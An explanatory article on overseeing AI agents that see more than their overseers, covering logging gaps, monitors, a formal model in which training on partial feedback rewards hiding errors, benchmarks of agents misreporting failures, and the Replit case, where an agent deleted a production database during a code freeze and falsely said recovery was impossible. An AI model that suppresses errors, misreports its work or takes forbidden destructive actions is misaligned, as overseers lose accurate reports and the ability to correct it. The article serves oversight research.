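# Human oversight of AI systems that see more than their overseers

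## What the system sees and what its overseers see

Human oversight of an AI system means checking what the system does, and stopping or correcting it when it goes wrong. The people or bodies responsible for this are its *overseers*. Overseeing a chatbot is fairly simple because the user reads the whole answer. It is harder to oversee an *agent*, an AI model that acts through tools such as a command line, a browser or a database connection. An agent may take hundreds of steps between the request and its closing message, and people never see most of what it reads along the way. The *information gap* is the difference between what the AI system can observe and what its overseer can observe. It became a practical matter by July 2026 at the latest, when agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

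### One agent, one database

In an invented but ordinary case, a company has an agent maintain its customer database and the gateway that connects its network to the internet. One night the agent receives a request to find out why backups have slowed and to fix them. It reads tables, configuration files, the list of running processes and the gateway's rules. To learn whether the disk or the network is causing the delay, it opens a port on the gateway, copies the customer table to a test machine outside the company and times the transfer. Then it changes a setting. The next backup runs quickly, and in the morning the database administrator finds a message saying that the problem is solved.

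The *state* of a system is everything that is true of it at a given moment, including its files, processes, permissions, network connections and stored data. In this case, the state includes the fact that a copy of the customer table is now on an outside machine. An *observation* is the part of the state, or of the record of it, that a given person or program receives. The agent's observation that night included the table, the port and the transfer, while the administrator's consisted of one message. The agent does not observe the whole state either. For instance, it may have no way of knowing that the company has promised its customers to keep their data in-house. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI assistants that act on their own initiative, describes the asymmetry as mutual: users can only infer an agent's intermediate plans, tool failures and sub-agent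 activity from outward signs, and the agent has only indirect access to what is going on in the user.

The administrator could find out more than the message contains, because software keeps *logs*, which are records of events in the program or network where an agent acts. How much they contain depends on settings that somebody chose or left at the default. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, lets its operators set which statements (commands to the database) it logs, and the default is "none". The next two levels cover changes to the database's structure and changes to its data. Reading a table, which is all that copying it out requires, is logged only at the highest level, "all".

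Network logs record different information about the night's activity. AWS's *Flow log records* explains that each record in Amazon's cloud covers one stream of traffic between two points over an interval. A sample line in AWS's *Flow log record examples* contains little more than two addresses, two ports, counts of 20 packets and 4,249 bytes, start and end times sixty seconds apart, and the word ACCEPT. The administrator could learn from such a line that data had gone to an unfamiliar address, but not that the data were customers' names.

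The fullest record is the *transcript* of the agent's run, which contains the instructions, the tool calls and their results, and, where the developer keeps it, the *chain of thought*, the text a model writes while reasoning, before or between its actions. An attentive reader of the transcript would find the command that copied the table. Whether the company receives the full transcript again depends on configuration. According to *Monitoring usage*, Anthropic's manual page on what the coding agent Claude Code reports to the organisation that uses it, detailed tracing is off by default. Once an administrator turns it on, the traces still omit the text of prompts, the details of tool inputs and the content that tools handle, unless the administrator enables those too. A default trace would therefore show that the agent ran a command at 02:14 and how long it took, but not what the command was.

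There are decent reasons for logs to leave things out. A log complete enough to show overseers everything the system saw would also duplicate the data the company wanted to protect. PostgreSQL's manual warns that logged statements may contain passwords in plain text, and a complete transcript of the backup job could well include customer records.

A *reviewer* is an overseer who examines particular actions or records. If the company has configured the agent to ask before it touches the gateway, the reviewer sees the proposed rule, perhaps at two in the morning, and can approve or reject it. If the reviewer works from the transcript instead, the problem is its length. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, cites a test in which five cooperating agents had to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart.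 The answer fits on one line, but the agents exchanged 90 messages, and the 7,230-word log would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

Companies therefore put a *monitor* in between. This is a program, often another model, that reads an agent's activity and raises alerts. Its *recall* is the share of real problems it finds, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases it flags. A company may also commission an *audit*, in which people who do not run the system examine it or its records.

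### Having the data and being able to judge them

Giving the administrator the whole transcript and the time to read it closes the information gap, but the administrator may still lack the skill to spot the problem. A lack of information and a lack of skill look alike from outside, since either can lead an overseer to approve something that should have been stopped, but they call for different remedies.

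Two cases from Passi and Singh's fieldwork in a biology laboratory that tests coding agents help to separate the conditions. In one, an agent had to compare the speeds of fruit flies with a lamp on and off by averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across the flies. Its figures fell within the permitted tolerance, and the researchers at first counted the run as a success. When they went through the steps, they found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The researchers lacked the information to find the error until they read the record of the steps, but they knew enough biology to recognize it once they did.

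The other case concerned labels on video frames. Python and MATLAB, two programming languages common in science, count from zero and one respectively, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this shifts every label by one frame. The code runs without errors and the plot looks plausible. A reviewer who had never been taught to look for this error could miss it even with every file open, so more logging would not help.

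People tend to hire an agent because they lack the skill to do the work themselves, and the same lack of skill leaves them unable to check the work. Kolt (2026) makes this point in *Governing AI Agents*, a law review article that applies the theory of delegation to AI.

### Where information drops out

Between the state and a competent overseer there are four points at which information can disappear.

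Some of what an agent does may never enter a record. PostgreSQL's default log setting is the plainest example, but even the fullest setting misses statements with simple syntax errors, which reach the log only through a separate setting for errors. In July 2025, Bauman, in *Doc update proposal for the note on log_statement in the runtime config*, asked PostgreSQL's developers to warn users that logging is best-effort and that a committed statement may not reach the log. Bossart (2026) committed a documentation change from that thread in August 2026. AWS skips network flow log records when traffic exceeds its internal capacity, and its *Flow logs limitations* lists kinds of traffic that the logs never capture. PostgreSQL also allows any superuser to change what it logs, and an agent in charge of upkeep may well be a superuser. The company would then be relying on the agent not to change a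 setting that controls the record of the agent's own work.

A record may also exist that the overseer cannot access. In the example, the test machine's logs belong to whoever runs the machine. Records can also be lost on the way to the overseer. In Cowork, an Anthropic agent for desktop work, the component that exports the logs runs inside the same virtual machine as the agent. Anthropic warns that if a company restricts outgoing traffic and forgets to exempt the log collector, the network silently drops the records. Regulators and outside researchers usually cannot access the records they need. Kolt observes that people outside the leading AI companies have little information about the design and safety testing of these systems, and no access to the training data of the best-known models.

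Overseers never open most of the records available to them because there are too many. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months, and about 1,000 conversations set off the moderate-severity alerts that went to staff for review. Staff relied on the monitor to have judged the rest correctly.

Finally, someone may read the record without understanding it, or understand it without passing it on. A network engineer who sees the flow record might mistake the transfer for a backup and have no reason to mention it to the database administrator, who would have known that backups go elsewhere. Agents that work in groups have the same problem. Passi and Singh mention failures in which one agent gives another incomplete information.

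The order of these points matters when a company decides what to fix. No monitor can find a query that the database did not log. If a company turns on every log without adding readers, it will mostly lose at the third point what it used to lose at the first.

### From event to notice

Information that is not lost at any of the four points can still arrive too late. The delay has several steps, illustrated here with invented times for the copied customer table.

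| Step | What happens | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The agent takes the action that matters | Tuesday, 02:14: the table leaves the network |
| Record | A log or transcript registers the action | Minutes later: the network log gains a flow record |
| Alert | A monitor or a person draws attention to the record | Wednesday: a traffic report lists an unfamiliar address |
| Recognition | An overseer grasps that there is a problem | Friday: the administrator matches the number of bytes to the customer table |
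| Attribution | Someone establishes which system, run and operator caused the event | Monday: the transcript ties the transfer to the backup job |
| Notice | The people affected learn of it | Two weeks later: the company writes to its customers |

The *detection delay* is the time from the event to recognition, in this case three days. Real incidents may not go through the steps in order. If a customer finds the data online and calls the company, the company recognizes the incident without any alert, and the customer has notice before anyone has begun attribution.

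Overseers can do less the later they learn of an action. An approval prompt lets them prevent it. An alert during the transfer might let them save half the table, but an alert on Wednesday only lets them limit what follows. The mathematician Norbert Wiener foresaw this difficulty in 1960, when he wrote of machines so fast that "we have not the data to intervene before the action is complete" (quoted in Kolt).

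Working out who was responsible for an action deserves its own step because logs often record this poorly. By default, a line in PostgreSQL's log begins with a time and a process number, and the user's name appears there only if an administrator adds it. When Claude works in a team's chat channel, it uses an identity shared by the whole organisation, and Anthropic advises administrators not to rely on the user fields to find out who gave it the task. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes a better design, which links every event arising from a single prompt with an identifier and records whether the user approved each action, rejected it, or had already given permissions under which it ran automatically. An investigator would still have to match those events to the database and gateway logs, probably by comparing times.

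### Principals and agents

Economists and lawyers were studying this asymmetry between people long before AI agents existed. They call whoever delegates a task the *principal* and whoever carries it out the *agent*, as with a client and a lawyer or shareholders and a manager. Jensen and Meckling gave the standard account of the costs in 1976. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes them as the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on assurances, and the residual loss that remains because the agent's decisions still differ from those the principal would have made. It applies this account to AI agents as a trade-off. If the company lets its agent change gateway rules without asking, it spends less on review but accepts that more actions can go wrong.

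None of this requires bad intentions. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) stresses that, in the economic model, conflicting interests are neither necessary nor sufficient for the problem. An agent with exactly the principal's goals can still do something unwelcome when the two have different information, as in the backup job. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) considers a more troubling case, in which an agent acts on information that only it has and does not share it. An overseer who sees only the outcome may not be able to tell the two cases apart.

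Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, an agent must make reasonable efforts to give the principal facts that the agent knows, or should know, the principal would want. Kolt considers this duty highly relevant to AI agents but hard to apply to them, because researchers cannot yet determine what a model "knows" or whether it reports this accurately. Other traditional tools, such as bonuses and the threat of dismissal, also work poorly on AI agents, which do not by default care about money or reputation as people do.

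That makes monitoring more important, and Kolt thinks AI agents differ from human agents here in ways that mostly make the overseer's job harder. They can work too fast and on too large a scale for any human supervisor to follow. A developer can also make any number of copies of a trained system, so a fault that would be limited to one human employee can appear in thousands of places on the same day. The obvious response is to use other AI agents as monitors, which Kolt calls promising, but the monitors are susceptible to the same faults as the agents they watch.

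No employer has a full record of what an employee read, typed and thought during a night shift, but AI agents can automatically produce detailed records of their activity, and their developers can also read the intermediate reasoning. Kolt acknowledges this advantage over employers but notes that the reasoning text can run to thousands of words for a single action and may not reflect how the model actually chose that action. A transcript also records only what passed through the agent. The transcript from the backup job would show the command that sent the customer table to the test machine, but not who has opened the copy since.

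## A mathematical model of feedback from people who see only part of the state

The database administrator who finds a fast backup and a reassuring message in the morning might well give the agent's work a good rating. If a developer trains the agent on such ratings, the information gap affects what the agent learns to do as well as what the administrator can catch. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out the mathematics of this effect for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers or runs and pick the better one. A program learns from their choices to score any run, and the developer trains the model to produce runs with high scores.

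Earlier theory assumed that the people making comparisons see everything that matters, in which case enough comparisons determine the best behaviour exactly. Lang and colleagues asked what happens when those people see only a log.

### States, observations and beliefs

A run passes through a sequence of states, written s. Each state has a reward, which measures how much the reviewer would care about that state if she knew of it. The *return* G(s) is the sum of the rewards along the run, though later rewards may count for less. The agent sees every state in full and chooses its actions by a rule called its *policy*, π. The true value of a policy, J(π), is the average return of the runs it produces.

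The reviewer sees only an observation o = O(s), such as the log that the run leaves behind. Different runs can leave the same log, so she has to guess which one took place. Her belief B(s|o) is the probability she gives to the sequence s after seeing o. She values an observed run at the return she expects under that belief:

V(o) = Σ B(s|o) · G(s), summed over all sequences s.

When she compares two observed runs, she usually picks the one she values more, but not always. The probability that she prefers o to o′ is

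P(o over o′) = σ(β · [V(o) − V(o′)]), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

If she values the two runs equally, she picks each with probability one half. The positive number β sets how reliably she picks the run she values more. Economists and computer scientists call such a chooser *Boltzmann-rational*. Real people are less consistent, and Lang and colleagues describe the assumption as optimistic and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad as those in the model.

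The belief can be almost anything, as long as its probabilities add up to one. It may come from careful reasoning about how the agent works, or from habit.

### What training then maximises

Ordinary RLHF contains no belief B. The program that learns the score treats the reviewer as if she had seen the whole run, so it looks for a return function G̃ that explains her choices by the formula σ(β · [G̃(s) − G̃(s′)]). With unlimited comparisons it knows exactly how often she prefers one run to another. It can then undo σ and read off the difference in score between any two runs. But her choices actually came from V, so the difference it reads off is V(O(s)) − V(O(s′)). Up to a constant, which makes no difference to what the agent should do, the program has learned

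Ĝ(s) = V(O(s)),

the return that the reviewer believes in after seeing the log of s. Training the agent on this score maximises Ĵ(π), the average of Ĝ over the policy's runs, in place of the true value J(π).

The argument requires *deterministic* observations, meaning that the same run always leaves the same log. If the log varied by chance, the reviewer's choice frequencies would mix several logs and the last step would fail. The model also assumes that observations depend only on the state of the environment. Lang and colleagues deliberately leave out direct reports from an agent about how its work turned out, although that is how the administrator learned about the backup.

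### A worked example

Suppose an agent installs a program and the installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth +1 and a failure −1. The agent can leave error messages in the log or suppress them. Suppressing them subtracts 0.1 on every run, because whoever maintains the machine later will have less information. An agent that shows errors therefore has a true value of 0 on average, and one that suppresses them has −0.1.

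The reviewer is certain that the installation failed if she sees an error message. When the log is clean, she assigns a 90% probability to success and 10% to a failure that the log happened to miss. She does not consider that the agent might suppress errors, so her estimate leaves out the 0.1 penalty for suppressing them. She values a clean log at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

| Run | Log | True return | Return the reviewer believes in |
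|---|---|---|---|
| Success, errors shown | Clean | 1 | 0.8 |
| Failure, errors shown | Error message | −1 | −1 |
| Success, errors suppressed | Clean | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Failure, errors suppressed | Clean | −1.1 | 0.8 |

The agent that shows errors leaves a clean log half the time, so its believed value is ½ × 0.8 + ½ × (−1) = −0.1. The agent that suppresses them always leaves a clean log, so its believed value is 0.8, and the feedback favours the worse policy. With β = 1, the reviewer prefers a clean log to an error message about 86% of the time. If she knew that both installations had failed, she would choose the one with the suppressed error slightly less than half the time.

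Higher scores for runs with clean logs are enough to cause this, even if the agent has no intention of deceiving anyone and does not know that a reviewer exists.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues describe the result using two kinds of error. The *overestimation error* of a run, E⁺(s) = max(0, Ĝ(s) − G(s)), is the amount by which the reviewer overrates it. The *underestimation error*, E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − Ĝ(s)), is the amount by which she underrates it. Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are the averages of these errors over the runs of a policy π.

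A policy π shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if Ē⁺ and Ĵ are both higher under π, meaning that the reviewer overestimates the agent's work more and the work looks better to her. A policy shows *overjustification* relative to the reference if Ē⁻ and J are both lower under π, meaning that the reviewer underestimates the work less but the work is actually worse. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how much work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

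In the installation example, suppressing errors raises the average overestimation from 0 to 0.95 and the believed value from −0.1 to 0.8, which is deceptive inflation. It also meets the definition of overjustification, because the average underestimation falls from 0.1 to 0.05 while the true value also falls. Underestimation falls because the reviewer's estimate of 0.8 is closer to the value of a suppressed success, 0.9, than to that of an ordinary success, 1. The name "overjustification" fits badly, since the agent has justified nothing, but the definitions are based on how errors and values change, and a single change in behaviour can satisfy both.

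The theorem concerns an agent that training has led to maximise Ĵ, the wrong measure. It assumes that observations are deterministic. Let π* be a truly optimal policy that does not maximise Ĵ, and let π̂ be a policy that maximises Ĵ but is not truly optimal. Then π̂ shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*.

The proof is short. For any run, E⁺ − E⁻ equals Ĝ − G, because one of the two errors is always zero and the other is the size of the gap. Averaging over a policy's runs gives

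Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π).

π̂ looks better than π* but is truly worse, so the right-hand side is larger for π̂ than for π*. The left-hand side must then be larger too, which requires a higher Ē⁺ or a lower Ē⁻. If Ē⁺ is higher, π̂ satisfies the definition of deceptive inflation, since its Ĵ is also higher. If Ē⁻ is lower, π̂ satisfies the definition of overjustification, since its J is also lower.

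The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions. It describes the form the failure takes when training on partial observations goes wrong, but does not establish that such training always goes wrong, or how often it does. Lang and colleagues also construct small cases in which the trained agent does exactly what it should even though the reviewer overrates it, since her mistakes do no harm if she still rates the best policy highest. In other cases they construct, the agent performs badly even though the reviewer underrates it.

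The result also applies to direct preference optimisation, a popular variant of RLHF that trains the model on the comparisons without a separate scoring program.

### Correcting for what the reviewer could not see

If the problem comes from treating the reviewer as if she saw everything, a developer could try to model what she did see. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, explain the idea with a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only hovering in front of it, so they rated hovering highly. A developer who knew the evaluators thought they were seeing a grasp could treat those ratings as approval of grasping, which would make the feedback useful again.

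Lang and colleagues find that even unlimited feedback determines the true return function only up to a constant and a set of changes they call the *ambiguity*. A change belongs to the ambiguity if it could come from altering the rewards of individual states and if, for every possible observation, it averages to zero under the reviewer's belief. (In linear algebra, this set is ker B ∩ im Γ, where the matrix B holds the beliefs and Γ turns rewards into returns.) Adding such a change to the true return function would not alter any of the reviewer's choices. If zero is the only such change, the feedback determines the return function up to a constant. Otherwise, no learning method can recover it without further assumptions.

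In the main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on its chips. The agent can suppress error messages by having the operating system discard them. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same message in the log whether or not the agent suppresses errors. A learner can therefore infer from the reviewer's choices only the average value she puts on success with and without suppression, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she thinks them equally likely, the learner could add 100 points to success with suppression and subtract 100 from success without it, and still be consistent with all her choices. An agent trained on those values would suppress errors every time.

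The installation example above is worse in this respect. The reviewer never suspects suppression, so her choices contain no information about how much she would mind it.

In another example, the ambiguity disappears. An agent installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a numerical library. The default settings log only errors, so a successful NumPy installation looks the same as no attempt at one. The reviewer can identify every other possible run from its log, and those runs share states with the two she can't tell apart. Her judgments of those runs determine the value of stopping after Python. The value of a successful but unlogged NumPy installation can then be calculated from the average value she assigns to the ambiguous log, provided she gives both explanations some probability.

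Lang and colleagues tested the correction in both settings with a simulated reviewer. They fitted rewards to her choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of runs, once in the ordinary way and once accounting for her belief. They then computed the best policy for the fitted rewards.

| Task and chance of success | The reviewer's reading of a missing message | Ordinary RLHF | With her belief modelled |
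|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% sure it hides a failure | Suppresses errors | Suppresses errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% sure it hides a failure | Tries the installation openly | Stops after the drivers (optimal) |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% sure of a silent success | Skips NumPy | Installs it quietly (optimal) |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% sure of a silent success | Installs it with a long log she dislikes | Installs it quietly (optimal) |

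The correction found the best policy in three of the four settings. Ambiguity explains the failure in the first row. The second row should have been ambiguous too, and Lang and colleagues attribute its good result to luck. Repeating the training ten times gave the same policies, but the experiments are weak evidence of how the correction would work in practice, because the environments had only about seven states and the learner had an exact model of the reviewer's belief, which the experimenters had written.

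Nobody knows a real reviewer's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred return, provided there is no ambiguity. They also concede that people in a complex environment do not form beliefs about entire sequences of states. Lang and Forré replace those sequences with *features*, broad properties of a run such as whether the hand held the ball. A reviewer's belief becomes a list of how strongly she thinks each feature is present. This version also covers a reviewer who sees everything but misjudges it, such as one who reads a whole mathematical proof but can't tell whether it is correct. The ambiguity disappears if her beliefs about the available observations span all the combinations of features that can occur.

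The developer still needs to know which features the reviewer thinks in. Lang and Forré suggest using a large pretrained model whose internal features are rich enough to translate into hers. This proposal is preliminary and untested. The other approach is to find out what the reviewer missed by asking the model or, for those with access, by searching its internals. Lang and colleagues regard reliably questioning the model in this way as an unsolved problem.

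### Assistants with good reasons to hide things

In RLHF, maximizing the agent's score can conflict with serving the reviewer's interests. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, removed that conflict to see whether an assistant would ever restrict what a person sees without it. They studied *assistance games*, in which a human and an AI assistant want the same thing, but only the human knows exactly what it is, and the assistant has to learn it. Either may see things that the other cannot.

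*Observation interference* means taking an action that gives the human a less informative signal than another available action would, when both have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. A signal is less informative than another if someone could produce it from the other by deleting or scrambling parts, without knowing the state.

When the assistant and the human share goals, the incentive from the installation example can reverse. Emmons and colleagues describe an assistant that installs CUDA on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 point if CUDA works and loses 2 if it does not. Without a log, running the experiment loses half a point on average, so the human does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging back on, the human runs the experiment only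 after a success and gains half a point on average. Revealing errors is the best policy here because the human uses the information to make a decision, rather than only to rate the assistant as a reviewer in RLHF does. They also prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere with what the human sees when both sides play optimally.

An assistant usually does have private information, though. In another example, a person asks for a list of the available CUDA versions, and only the assistant can see which of them work with the rest of the software. If it cannot send a message, its best move is to remove the incompatible versions from the list, which helps the person choose better even though she sees less. If she knows that the assistant filters lists this way, she also learns that the remaining versions are compatible, which the complete list would not have shown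 her. For this reason, Emmons and colleagues distinguish interference by a single action from interference by a whole policy, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere. A free and unlimited channel for messages also removes the need to filter. In practice, messages take time to read and people misunderstand them, so they expect assistants to still have an incentive to filter.

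A second incentive comes from the assistant's need to learn what the human wants. Someone choosing between two computers that both lack a graphics chip reveals nothing about whether she wants one. An assistant that will make many such choices for her later could make one of the computers appear to have one and watch which she picks. This is optimal in the model if she picks whichever option looks best to her. Many users would call it lying, whatever the assistant's motives, and two-way communication makes it unnecessary.

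The remaining incentive comes from human error and does not depend on either side having private information. Suppose that one of two settings for a command is useless and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual page gives the exact values, while a short summary only names the better setting, which is worth 4 on average. A person who follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 makes more mistakes when the settings seem closer in value. She gets about 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, so even an assistant that fully shares her interests has a slight incentive to withhold information from her.

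These results complicate any rule that an agent should always show people everything. A filtered list can help a person make a choice but be useless to an auditor who wants to know what the assistant removed. Keeping the complete output in a log can meet both needs. Emmons and colleagues also simulated a shopping task in which hiding products conveys what the assistant knows but prevents the human from using what only they know. The assistant had a stronger incentive to hide products when it had more private information, which is a concern for agents that see far more than their users.

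### Can reviewers learn to distrust a clean log?

In Lang and colleagues' model, the reviewer's belief stays the same however the agent changes during training, but people learn from experience. A reviewer who has found a few broken installations behind clean logs would surely stop being 90% confident.

Lang and colleagues prove that if the person giving feedback knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, Ĵ would equal J and the problem would disappear. Emmons and colleagues show, for assistance games, that someone who knows the assistant's policy keeps well-calibrated beliefs even while the assistant interferes with observations. If the policy changes between rounds, it is enough to know the starting policy, how the assistant updates it and how the environment works. An accurate prior over policies is also enough. A person comparing two logs from a partly trained language model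 has none of this information.

Imperfect learning helps surprisingly little. Suppose the reviewer in the installation example learns that her agent suppresses errors and that half of its clean logs hide a failure. She now correctly values a clean log at ½ × 0.9 + ½ × (−1.1) = −0.1, while an error message is still worth −1 to her. If she continues to judge runs by their logs, suppression has a believed value of −0.1 and showing errors has ½ × (−0.1) + ½ × (−1) = −0.55, so the feedback still favours hiding errors even though her distrust is accurate. An agent that began to show its errors would get no credit for its clean logs becoming reliable, because she applies the same distrust to every clean log. The incentive would reverse only if she preferred an error message to a clean log. With a penalty of 0.1 for suppression, she would have to be more than 95% sure that a clean log hides a failure.

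The CUDA example has a similar threshold. Installing the drivers and stopping is worth 1. Trying CUDA and failing visibly lowers the total to −4, and hiding the failure lowers it by a further r. The reviewer's suspicion is the probability she gives to a hidden failure when the log does not mention CUDA. If CUDA is likely enough to work that it is worth trying, RLHF selects suppression whenever her suspicion is below 5/(5 + r). This threshold is about 83% for r = 1 and 50% for r = 5, so a reviewer who strongly objects to concealment needs less suspicion to deter it.

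Suspicion above the threshold causes a different problem. If CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, the agent should install the drivers and stop, for a return of 1. But a suspicious reviewer may take the silence about CUDA for a concealed failure. With a suspicion of 90% and r = 1, training selects an agent that openly attempts the CUDA installation anyway, for an average return of −2.5, because a visible failure looks better to the reviewer than an unexplained silence. This is an example of overjustification, shown in the second row of the table above.

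The reviewer also can't always solve the problem by choosing more cleverly between logs. Lang and colleagues give a case with three actions in which the best action usually produces the same observation as a mediocre one, but occasionally leads to the visibly different outcome of the third. Whatever preferences a reviewer expresses between the two observations, ordinary RLHF selects the mediocre action or the third one, never the best.

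*RLHS* (2025), which proposes training on feedback given with hindsight, points out that Lang and colleagues' model counts only what happens during the interaction. A reviewer who sees the entire state at the end of a run may still misjudge its later consequences. Even if the database administrator had known about the copied customer table on Tuesday night, nobody could have known then whether anyone would misuse it.

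### Evidence from language-model agents

The closest thing to a direct test of the mechanism is a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, which Lang and Forré cite. In it, models trained on human feedback led people with limited time or competence to overrate the models' answers and programs. This supports the general prediction, but those people may have missed errors because they lacked skill or time rather than because anything was hidden from them.

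Studies of agents have found the behaviour the model describes but have not established its cause. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) examines what agents report after their tools or files fail. In ten runs that its authors selected as illustrations, the execution log contained lines such as "Dose found: None", and the agent then gave a confident answer that no source supported. Some agents silently substituted another source or created a fake file. The authors suspect a general incentive to finish the task, because they saw the pattern in several model families and in subjects from medicine to finance. Because these runs were selected as illustrations, they cannot show how common the behaviour is.

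*AgentDecept* (2026) is a more systematic test, with 477 scenarios that put an agent under pressure and matching versions without the pressure. It compares the agents' reports with records of what they did. Rates of deception varied widely among the nine models tested. Some agents claimed to have completed a task after execution failed, and some left out limitations they knew about. Such cases were concentrated in scenarios where someone in authority gave an instruction or where tools or files were corrupted. These reports are the agent's own account of its work, which the original mathematical model excludes. The benchmark also tests models only after training, so its results cannot show whether training on partial feedback caused the behaviour or something else did.

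Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the training itself in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. The agent still earns a reward based on what the evaluator sees, but a monitor reads the whole transcript and describes in words any deception it finds. A separate verifier checks the monitor's claim against the transcript. If the claim holds up, the verifier rewards the monitor and penalises the agent. The monitor trains alongside the agent so that the agent does not evade it for long.

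Their theory starts from an inequality that follows from the work of Lang and colleagues. A truly worse policy can look optimal only if the evaluator's error favours it by at least as much as it loses in true value. To remove the incentive to choose that policy, the expected penalty must exceed its apparent advantage. In the installation example, suppression looks 0.9 better per run, and the agent has a failure to hide in half of the runs. If a monitor catches every hidden failure, the penalty for each must therefore exceed 1.8. If it catches only half of them, the penalty must exceed 3.6. Li and colleagues prove that a fallible verifier is sufficient if its errors are small enough that correct claims still rank above incorrect ones and the remaining penalty still outweighs the gain.

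They tested the method on three small open models, Gemma3-4B and the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3. It beat the strongest alternative by 26.0% at reducing deception in role-playing tasks. In tasks completed without deception, it beat the strongest alternative by 15.3% on a search benchmark and 39.8% on a simulated shopping site. The gains persisted when a notably weaker monitor supervised a stronger agent. These results are encouraging, but the models were far smaller than those that run commercial agents, and the transcripts held everything the monitor needed. Such a monitor would have a good chance of catching the CUDA agent, because the transcript still contains the command that discarded the error message.

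## Approval prompts in coding agents

An approval prompt shows a person a command before it runs, when they can still refuse it, whereas a transcript shows it only afterward. These prompts are the usual form of live oversight for coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write software and run commands on a user's computer.

### One prompt, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a phone number column to a web shop's customer table. The agent reads the code, writes a short script and proposes to run it. No existing rule permits the command, so the program around the agent shows the developer `python3 migrate.py` and a short explanation, "Adds the phone column". The developer can refuse. OpenAI's Codex also lets users approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session.

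The prompt leaves out most of what decides whether the command is safe. The script may add the column, or it may delete the table and build a new one, which is harmless if the table holds only test data. The script finds its database through an environment variable, a named setting that programs can read, and the command looks the same whether that setting points to a test database or the live one. The risk also depends on the credentials loaded in the session, because an administrator's account could let the command erase every order, while a read-only account would at worst produce an error message.

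It is not always easy to check which database is in use. On Replit, a platform where people build apps by instructing an agent, the variable DATABASE_URL refers to the development database in the editor and to the production database, which holds live data, in the published app. Another variable, REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT, can have the value "production" in the editor even though the editor is using the development database, because it describes Replit's platform and not the user's app. Even a careful user who checks that variable could wrongly conclude that the editor is using the production database.

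*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Some show only a request to allow "this action". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). One such prompt was for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

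Even a user who opens the script may not find the danger there. One command might copy a customer list to a shared folder and a later one make the folder public, though neither looks alarming by itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) treats this as the new difficulty that agents add to older permission screens, since the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. It also cites Wang (2026) on "approval laundering", in which the action that runs differs from the one the user approved.

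### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, and according to SFist (2025) he had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent still deleted the production database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

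The freeze and the directive were only text in the agent's instructions, and nothing in the software paused the agent when it ignored them, so Lemkin never had the chance to refuse. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters and concludes that Replit's design made a real freeze impossible to enforce. On 20 July, after the data was restored, Lemkin posted that the agent had broken the freeze again within seconds of his complaint about it.

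He also did not know that his preview and his live app used the same database, and had not imagined that they could. A prompt describing the command as a change to the preview would probably have looked harmless to him.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback function, which returns an app to an earlier checkpoint, could not restore it. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked, as he wrote on 19 July in a post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). He could have checked the claim in Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack found listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. SaaStr attributes the error partly to the agent's lack of access to Replit's internal documentation. If so, the agent, which could see and change the live data, had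 less information about recovery than a user who had read the guide.

An agent that wrongly reports data as permanently lost can cause the user to lose it. Neon, the company that hosted these databases for Replit, typically kept their history for up to seven days. A user who believed the agent and spent two weeks rebuilding the data by hand could have let the recoverable copy expire.

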